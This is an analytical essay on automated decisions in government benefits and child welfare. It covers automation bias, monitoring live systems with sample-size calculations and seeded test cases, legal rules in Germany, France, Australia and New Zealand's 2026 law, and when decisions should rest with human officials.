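If a system's first 500 recommendations are good, checking the next one seems a poor use of a reviewer's time. Skipping checks may be reasonable while the system stays accurate, but reviewers can keep skipping them after its accuracy declines. Spatola (2026) summarises his experimental research on growing reliance on AI in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. People relied more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers than when it helped them think a question through. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were less able to notice even obvious errors.

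Spatola's article raises a problem for short trials, because the tools that save the most time in the first month may be the ones that weaken checking later. Spatola thinks workplace pressure strengthens this effect, since questioning the system usually takes longer than agreeing with it. The article gives no figures, so it does not show how large the effect is or how quickly it appears. He recommends testing whether staff can still detect failures after using a system for a long time.

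Medical evidence suggests that experience does not prevent people from being misled by wrong automated advice. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate. The study shows only this immediate effect, and does not show that using AI had made the radiologists less skilled.

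Loss of skill means that reviewers become worse at deciding without the tool, because experienced staff lose practice or because new staff never learn to work unaided. Staff turnover makes the second cause important. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, only about a third of those who worked there before the tool was introduced will remain after five years.

Cheng and Chouldechova compared 11 senior screeners in Allegheny County, who had worked there before the tool was introduced, with 16 junior screeners who arrived later and 49 temporary staff. The decisions of less experienced staff followed the displayed score more closely, while senior screeners investigated more families at almost every score. However, they found no evidence that senior screeners were better at making up for the faulty scores.

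This is mildly reassuring, but the groups were small and the comparison of faulty scores ended in July 2018, less than two years after launch. The newer staff still had experienced colleagues to learn from. The study did not measure whose decisions were better, so closer agreement with a score is not evidence of lower skill. None of these studies tested how well officials worked without the tool before and after long use, so it is still unknown whether administrative staff lose skill. An agency could find out for its own staff by having them decide a set of files unaided before launch, and comparable sets every year afterwards.

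Reviewers can also come to rely on a tool less over time, as Kentucky's judges did when they returned to their old habits. A score's effect on decisions can weaken even while staff open it more often.

### Monitoring a system in use

The simplest check would have caught Allegheny County's fault early. An agency can save the inputs the live system used, recalculate a sample of scores from the complete records a few weeks later, and compare the two. Some differences are normal, because an investigation may change who counts as the suspected perpetrator. But a variable that is zero in half of the live cases and only a tenth of the completed records is almost certainly faulty. The agency should also track how often the tool gives each recommendation, since at ICE the share of release recommendations fell to zero in a day.

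An agency can see how the output affects decisions by having officials decide a random sample of cases without it. This also keeps staff in practice and provides records that the current score has not influenced. But withholding a useful score may harm people, as the Colorado trial suggests. It is safer to have one official decide the case with the output and a second official decide the same file without it, with only the first decision taking effect. This shows the output's influence, but not what would have happened if the agency had acted on the second decision. An agency that uses a selection tool also needs to check a random sample of the claims the tool did not select.

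An agency needs to measure accuracy separately for each group and period, because errors can rise for one group while the total stays the same. Suppose an agency wrongly decides 300 of 10,000 claims in each of two years. Errors in the 1,000 claims from people with irregular wages could have tripled from 30 to 90 while errors in the other 9,000 fell from 270 to 210.

Small samples will miss changes that matter. Suppose an agency wants to detect a rise in wrong outcomes from 2% to 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size (the power). For a two-sided test, the number of cases that experts must check in each period is

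*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance level and power. The terms in the second bracket measure how much the two error rates vary by chance. The formula gives very different numbers for other increases.

| Rise in wrong outcomes | Cases to check in each period |
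|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | About 3,820 |
| 2% to 4% | About 1,140 |
| 2% to 6% | About 370 |

If checking a file takes half an hour, 1,140 files take 570 hours, or about 15 weeks of one person's time. An agency that checked only 200 files in each period would detect a doubling from 2% to 4% only about one time in five, so a finding of "no significant change" would not be evidence that the system was still safe. To detect the same rise in each of five groups, the agency would need about 1,140 files from each group. A small office may have to combine several periods or share the work with other offices that use the same tool. The calculation assumes that experts can establish the right answer, which is more realistic for benefit calculations than for predictions.

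Experts should check accepted outputs and overrides separately. For example, reviewers might override 100 outputs in each of two years, correcting an error in 70 cases the first year but only 45 the second. If each decision has only two possible outcomes, the remaining overrides replace a correct output with a wrong one, so the reviewers improved accuracy in the first year and reduced it in the second. The system may be making fewer errors, or the reviewers may have become worse at recognising them. The error rate among all outputs helps to show which has happened.

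Seeded test cases measure reviewers' performance more directly. The agency inserts files with known errors into the ordinary workload and intercepts them before any decision takes effect. Because every seeded file contains an error, the agency needs far fewer files than it would in a random sample. If reviewers catch the error in 40 of 50 seeded files in one period and 30 of 50 in a later one, the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The files should resemble real cases closely enough that staff do not recognise them, and their errors should vary. However, they test only for mistakes that somebody has thought of, so they would not reveal an unknown fault in a live database.

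Monitoring protects people only if agencies act on bad results. The AI Act will require agencies to suspend a high-risk system in some circumstances, but a workable rule has to name the result that triggers suspension and the official who must act on it. An agency should decide both before launch, before anyone has an interest in defending the system's savings. If a data feed fails or a formula contradicts the law, the agency should suspend the system at once, because waiting for 1,140 checked cases would add to the harm. For a gradual rise in errors, a statistical trigger makes more sense, perhaps with a second sample to confirm it, since about one comparison in 20 will give a false alarm even when nothing has changed.

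The rule also needs a fallback. If the agency suspends a tool that selects or summarises cases, staff have to do that work themselves, and there may be too few of them or they may be out of practice. Short staffing alone led Allegheny County's screeners to resort to sorting reports into piles. An agency can test its fallback by switching the tool off for a day on a small part of the workload, with extra staff ready to help.

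## Which decisions should rest on human judgment

Whether a person should make a decision depends partly on whether a person or the automated system would make fewer mistakes, and partly on what the agency owes the person affected. Monitoring can show whether reviewers still catch errors, but it can't settle this question. Legal writers give five main reasons for reserving a decision to people: the law grants discretion, the case depends on facts that aren't in any record, the person affected has a right to a hearing and reasons, someone must be accountable for the result, or a mistake would cause serious or irreversible harm. Several of these reasons justify less than having an official decide every case.

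### Discretion and missing facts

An official with discretion has to consider each case. Someone who applies a fixed rule and never asks whether the case deserves an exception "fetters" the discretion, and courts in common-law countries such as England and Australia treat the resulting decision as unlawful. A program that only applies fixed rules fetters the discretion in every case it decides.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the US legal scholar Danielle Citron would let agencies automate rules but leave standards to people. A rule, such as refusing anyone who earns above a set amount, fixes the outcome in advance, while a standard, such as "good reason" for missing an interview, requires an official's judgment. Programmers can still make mistakes when they translate rules into code. They put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system, in effect changing the law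 without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires.

Spanish and Italian lawyers discuss a similar limit under the name "reserve of humanity". Juli Ponce Solé, a Spanish scholar of administrative law, argues that using discretion well takes empathy, which machines lack. But in 2019 Italy's Council of State accepted that agencies could in principle use algorithms for discretionary decisions too, provided that the agency can explain the algorithm and an official can check and reject its result.

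Discretion is a strong reason to keep human judgment where officials actually use it. Poland's employment advisers formally had discretion but were too busy, and too wary of their managers, to use it openly. A legislature can also replace discretion with a rule, which removes this reason. The argument from discretion therefore rules out an agency quietly automating a choice that the law gives to officials, but it can't determine how much choice a legislature should give them.

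Missing facts are a problem even when the law leaves no choice. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging whether a rule derived from data treats someone fairly by considering how far it takes the individual into account, how uncertain it is, and how much harm it could do. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automation tends to favour facts that a computer can count, which changes the decision itself. For example, an agency can end up asking how many earlier reports it has received instead of whether a parent is coping.

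Involving a person does not guarantee that a fact the system missed will affect the outcome. *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026), by the New Zealand charity CCS Disability Action, describes a man whose wife has young-onset dementia. He spent about a year trying to stop the benefits ministry from sending her automated notices about work. Staff agreed with him but found the system hard to interrupt.

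Under German law, an authority that automates its decisions must still consider relevant facts that the person states and the automated process would not pick up. Tax returns, for instance, have a free-text box, and a taxpayer who uses it can have an official look at the return. People can therefore reach an official when the records are incomplete, without an official having to review every file. But this helps only those who know what is missing. Ana did not know that the payroll register showed two months' wages in March, so she had no reason to explain them. An agency can reduce this problem if, before deciding, it shows people the data it holds and asks whether the data are correct.

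### Hearings, responsibility and grave harm

Disabled people in the United States have gone to court after algorithms cut their benefits. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) draws lessons from these cases about due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. In one of them, *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court in Idaho held that the state violated due process by using an unreliable formula to set disabled people's care budgets and by sending notices that failed to explain the cuts. A reliable formula and proper notices would have resolved both complaints, whether a person or an algorithm made the decision.

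The need to give reasons is therefore, by itself, a weak ground for reserving a decision to a person. A rule-based program can output the exact reasons it refused a claim, while an official may give reasons that had little to do with the choice. The need for a hearing is a stronger ground, because a claimant who disputes an accusation needs somebody who will listen, ask a follow-up question and possibly reach a different conclusion. The official who reconsidered Ana's refusal had the power to change it, but Ana never got the chance to explain her wages.

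Responsibility does not require an official in every case either. In *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), the New Zealand Court of Appeal considered a criminal record that showed the wrong number of convictions because software had confused conviction dates with sentencing dates. The government argued that courts could not review an error made by an automated system. According to *Automation under review* (2026), a note on the case by the law firm Simpson Grierson, the court rejected that argument and held the justice ministry responsible for the system's accuracy. But the court left the law on this point open because the ministry had already corrected the record.

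The person who answers for a decision should be able to change whatever caused the mistake. A caseworker can correct one award but not the formula, so, as Green objects, putting the caseworker's name on every award may only protect the managers who chose the formula. Naming a manager responsible for the system makes more sense, as long as that manager must answer to someone outside the project.

Accuracy matters more when the possible harm is grave, but officials aren't always more accurate than programs. If officials make eight serious mistakes in 1,000 cases and a program makes five, the gravity of the harm is a reason to prefer the program. People may worry about automation because a faulty program can repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases before anyone notices, whereas officials' mistakes are partly scattered. Irreversible harm is a good reason to wait before acting and to have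 someone check the evidence independently, but a much weaker reason to have an official approve each output on the screen where it appears.

### The case for a machine decision

Officials get tired, disagree about the same file and bring prejudices to their work, whereas a fixed program gives identical claims the same answer. Most of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm. Careful consideration can also harm claimants by delaying their awards, because they still have to pay rent while they wait.

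Aziz Huq, a US legal scholar, rejects a general right to a human decision. He finds that neither accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, nor harm to others justifies one. If machine errors are no harder to correct than human ones, he sees no reason to prefer people. He wants "better machines rather than their substitution with humans", and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision that people could enforce in court. *A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, reports his concession that machine learning may handle some decisions less well than people do. Some other scholars go further than Huq and would require agencies to automate where a machine outperforms people.

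Solove and Matsumi argue that human failings do not by themselves justify automating a decision, because decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms may never be able to weigh. They also think adding a human reviewer is not enough by itself, because people often review algorithmic outputs badly.

Huq's proposal suits predictions better than entitlements. Most claimants with a well-calibrated fraud score of 30% are honest, and each of them has received the kind of decision that Huq's right guarantees. An investigator can reasonably start from such a score. But Ana is legally entitled to 280 euros, and the system being right about most people would not justify denying her that amount. She would also struggle to prove poor calibration, because the agency holds the data and, with selective labels, may not itself know how well calibrated the system is.

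A related objection is that appeals can add more errors than they correct. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* imagines wealthy parents who contest low school grades that were correct and persuade reviewers to raise them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 grades are wrong. If reviewers correct 8 of these but raise 15 that were correct, the number of errors rises to 57. The essay therefore argues that review should concentrate on the system's overall performance.

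The example shows a real risk, but benefit appeals often differ from it. In Robodebt, tribunal members ruled correctly on income averaging, but the harm continued because nobody applied their rulings to other people's debts. An agency needs to review individual cases to give each person what the law provides, and to review cases together to find the cause of repeated mistakes.

### Where legal systems draw the line

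Section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion over the outcome nor a "margin of assessment". A margin of assessment lets an authority apply a vague legal term without full court review, as when an examiner marks an oral exam. The German rule is close to Citron's.

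Tax and social benefits, where agencies have most reason to automate, have their own codes. For benefits, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code allows full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. A German rent supplement would fall under this section, which does not expressly exclude discretion. The section works only if the system can recognise an unusual case, and the EDPS warns against assuming that it will.

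French law restricts the software more than the type of decision. On 12 June 2018, the Constitutional Council upheld a law that lets authorities make individual decisions solely by algorithm. The authority must tell people that it used an algorithm, explain its main features on request, and allow an appeal, which it may not decide by algorithm alone. It may not use sensitive data in these automated decisions. The Council added that the authority must control the algorithm well enough to explain in detail how the algorithm handled the person's case. An authority therefore cannot rely solely on an algorithm that changes its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

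This is a useful limit on machine learning, but simple software can also do serious harm. An official could have explained Robodebt's averaging formula in two sentences, but the formula contradicted the law on entitlement.

An Australian court has held that there may be no decision without a human mental process. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer entered details into a template, and the computer produced a letter telling Pintarich that a payment of about A$839,000 would settle his debt, including interest. He paid, but the tax office later demanded more interest. Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office, holding that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that the officer had never decided to waive the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, warning that the majority's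 view could let agencies disown what they had told people.

The requirement that a human mind reach the decision hurt the person it might seem to protect, because he could not rely on a letter in his favour. Some Australian statutes, including the one on social security, avoid this problem by treating a program's decision as the agency's own.

### New Zealand's 2026 law

New Zealand has recently moved away from limits like Germany's. Its Social Security Act used to allow automation only for a few listed matters. The explanatory note in the New Zealand Government's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* says that the bill removes this restriction, so the Ministry of Social Development can approve an automated system to make "any decision" under the provisions covered. Parliament passed the bill under urgency at the end of May 2026, without public submissions. The New Zealand Parliament's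 *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) page records that it became law on 4 June. The automation power took effect on 1 July.

The government presents the law as a way to free staff from routine work. Scott Simpson, who introduced the bill in Parliament, said that the ministry would automate "simple, rules based decisions" and keep human judgment where people need it (1News, *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions*, 2026). The minister, Louise Upston, expects fewer delays, errors and unnecessary debts. Her party, National, adds in *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) that the law does not change who is eligible. Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service, promises in *Modernising our processes* (2026) that the systems will not use generative AI and that a person will review any decision a client challenges.

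Opponents object to how broad the power is and how quickly Parliament granted it. In *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival* (2026), Ricardo Menéndez March of the Green Party compares the law to Robodebt. In the parliamentary debate, Labour's Helen White argued that people who are already isolated need human contact from the welfare system. The Privacy Commissioner's office welcomed the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about the general power, according to the disclosure statement in the Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026).

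The ministry's standard for automated decisions gives the critics some support. Work and Income says that the ministry can automate decisions that need no discretion. But the full standard, published in the New Zealand Gazette as *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), also covers discretionary decisions. Before automating these, the ministry must identify the legal risks, and the "business owner", who is accountable for the process, must remove, reduce or simply accept them. The chief executive can approve exceptions to the standard.

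The standard contains real protections. Whoever reviews a challenged decision must have the power to correct it and to look beyond the automated step. The ministry must monitor each system and check compliance at least every three years. If it cannot sufficiently reduce bias, it must add substantial human involvement, although the experiments in Italy and Germany suggest that reviewers may not remove bias. The ministry can rewrite the standard without Parliament, as CCS Disability Action points out, but the new law requires the standard to cover human oversight, discrimination and five other topics. The ministry must also consult the Human Rights Commission and the Privacy Commissioner when it changes the standard.

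The charity wants the ministry to keep automation out of disability-related decisions until the New Zealand Law Commission finishes reviewing automated government decisions. The Commission plans to consult the public in 2027 and report by mid-2028. The Law Commission in the UK has a similar project and, according to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*, considers judicial review "not well-suited" to scrutinising such decisions.

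### Automatic grants and automatic refusals

None of these laws makes its main distinction between decisions for and against the claimant, although the difference matters a great deal. Automatic grants give people money sooner and the agency bears the cost of most mistakes, but when an automatic refusal or suspension is wrong, the claimant has to find the mistake, often while short of money.

New Zealand's annual benefit reviews began in March 2026 under a 2025 law. Under the design in the Ministry of Social Development's *Appendix 1*, a payment continues automatically if the client confirms that nothing has changed, and stops automatically if the client doesn't reply. If the client reports a change, a staff member deals with it.

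The design failed where its human and automated parts met. More clients reported changes than the ministry had expected, many of them by post, and staff fell behind. Some payments then stopped before anyone had read the forms. The ministry's review of the failure found that 2,460 people lost their main benefit and 11,990 lost supplementary help (Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m*). By then, the ministry had undertaken about 137,000 reviews, some of them automatically (Ministry of Social Development's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments*), so there was roughly one suspension for every ten reviews. Before the extent of the problem became public, Prime Minister Christopher Luxon had told Parliament he was confident the reviews had not led to such errors (Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits*).

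Another 16,720 pensioners and veterans wrongly lost a winter energy payment because the law's drafters had forgotten to exempt it. Staff reported the problem from the end of April but were told that the system was working as the legislation required, which was technically correct. Senior managers learned of it on 13 August. An official deciding each case would have had to apply the same faulty law, so the people affected needed someone to pass the staff's warning on to senior managers.

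The harm in the first failure came from one automated step, the suspension of payments, so critics could fairly blame automation for it. If payments had continued until an official had read each form, the ministry would have made some overpayments because of the backlog, but claimants would have kept their income.

An agency can choose the default using the same arithmetic as for overrides. Suppose that 100 people miss a deadline, 70 of them are still entitled to NZ$300 a week, and staff need three weeks to check. Continuing to pay everyone costs NZ$27,000 in overpayments, while stopping the payments withholds NZ$63,000 from people who are entitled to it. If a wrongful stop does four times as much harm per dollar as a wrongful payment, an automatic stop does more good than harm only when more than 80% of those affected are no longer entitled. An agency can estimate that share by contacting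 a random sample of people who did not reply.

This preference for automatic grants has limits. An award of 100 euros to someone entitled to 280 is partly a refusal, so the agency should treat it as one. A grant is also worth less than it appears if the agency later reclaims money it overpaid by its own mistake, as US food assistance rules require. When a benefit is scarce, such as social housing, granting it to one applicant means a longer wait for another.

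Defaults can also save money at claimants' expense. Under the 2026 law, New Zealand removes a child from a parent's benefit at 18 unless the parent confirms that the child is still dependent and in education. The ministry expects this to save about NZ$20.5 million over five years and predicts no savings from the rest of the law. Some of the savings will come from parents who are no longer entitled to the money, but some may come from parents who are still entitled and don't reply.

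### What the public accepts

Studies suggest that people's views of automated decisions depend on the decision and on how researchers ask about it. In a 2018 survey by the Pew Research Center, 56% of US adults found it unacceptable to use an algorithm to assess people for parole, and 68% objected to a personal finance score built from consumer data. But *In AI We Trust?* (Araujo et al., 2020) found that Dutch adults asked about specific decisions often rated automated decisions as highly as those of human experts, or higher. Min Kyung Lee (2018) found that people considered algorithms as fair as managers at assigning and scheduling work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating workers. All three studies predate today's language models, so attitudes may have changed.

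In *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026) had 43 people use a self-service kiosk for two tasks with different stakes, renewing an identity card and applying for social housing. A researcher secretly operated the kiosk. Each participant used one of three arrangements: AI alone, AI under human supervision, or a person with AI advice. Neither the stakes nor the arrangement had a statistically significant effect on participants' ratings. In interviews, however, participants said they wanted human involvement that was more than symbolic, with a chance to explain their circumstances before a decision and to appeal afterwards.

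The small sample is a simpler explanation than the researchers' suggestion that standard questionnaires miss what people care about. With about 14 people in each arrangement, comparing two arrangements could reliably detect only differences of around one standard deviation or more, which is very large. The interviews are better evidence of what people value, though not of how many people share those values.

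Public acceptance is a good reason to choose one lawful and accurate process over another, because people may avoid a service they distrust, but it can't make a process lawful or accurate. Most people who answer a survey on fraud checks will never face one, so their approval is weak evidence of what the agency owes those who do. Their disapproval is also limited evidence, because people tend to forgive a human error more readily than the same error by an algorithm. Agencies should survey claimants who have been through a process separately, because they know more about its burdens than the general public does.

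### Three decisions

The table applies the reasons for reserving decisions for people to three common cases. It leaves out responsibility because someone should answer for the system in all three.

| | Renewing an identity card | Stopping a benefit for suspected fraud | Investigating a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | Almost none | Little in the finding of fraud, more in the penalty | A great deal, except where the law requires or forbids an investigation |
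| Facts outside the records | Rare, such as a face changed by injury | Usually the reason for a wrong statement | Nearly always, including the allegation itself |
| Hearing before the decision | Needed only before a refusal | Needed | Sometimes dangerous for the child |
| Harm from a mistake | Delay, or a card for an impostor | No money for rent or food | Serious injury to a child, or a needless intrusion |

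An agency can safely renew most identity cards automatically. The records hold nearly everything relevant, and few applicants would gain from an interview. If the photograph does not match or the records conflict, the system should pass the application to an official rather than refuse it. Automatic approval still carries some risk because an impostor with a genuine card can harm the person whose name is on it. The agency should therefore check a random sample of approvals, and perhaps have an official review applications in which the applicant reports both a lost card and a new address.

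A person must decide whether to stop a benefit for fraud, because fraud depends on what the claimant knew and intended. In most of the fraud findings that Michigan reversed, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. A program can compare wages and calculate a possible overpayment, but it can't infer intent from those figures. An official should contact the claimant and examine the original records before stopping payments. The agency should normally keep paying during this review and set its staff a deadline, so that an honest claimant doesn't spend months under suspicion. It could make an exception where it has strong evidence that the payments are going to someone who stole the claimant's identity.

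Deciding whether to investigate a family is harder, because visiting every family the agency is unsure about intrudes on many who have done nothing wrong, while leaving them alone may miss a child in danger. The best evidence, from the Colorado trial, supports giving the decision to a team that hears the allegation and also sees a score. Where the law requires an investigation, as it does there for a clear allegation of sexual abuse, software could open the case at once without waiting for the next morning's meeting. Staff should still look for serious allegations that the software missed.

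The case for having people make this last decision rests mainly on what they currently know and how well they use it. A model that could read the allegation might some day choose which families to visit more accurately than a team does. The agency would then have to compare the model with teams that have the present score, measuring harm to children and needless visits. A better model would weaken the argument that people have facts the model lacks, but an investigator would still have to listen to the parents and child before anyone decided what should happen to the family.
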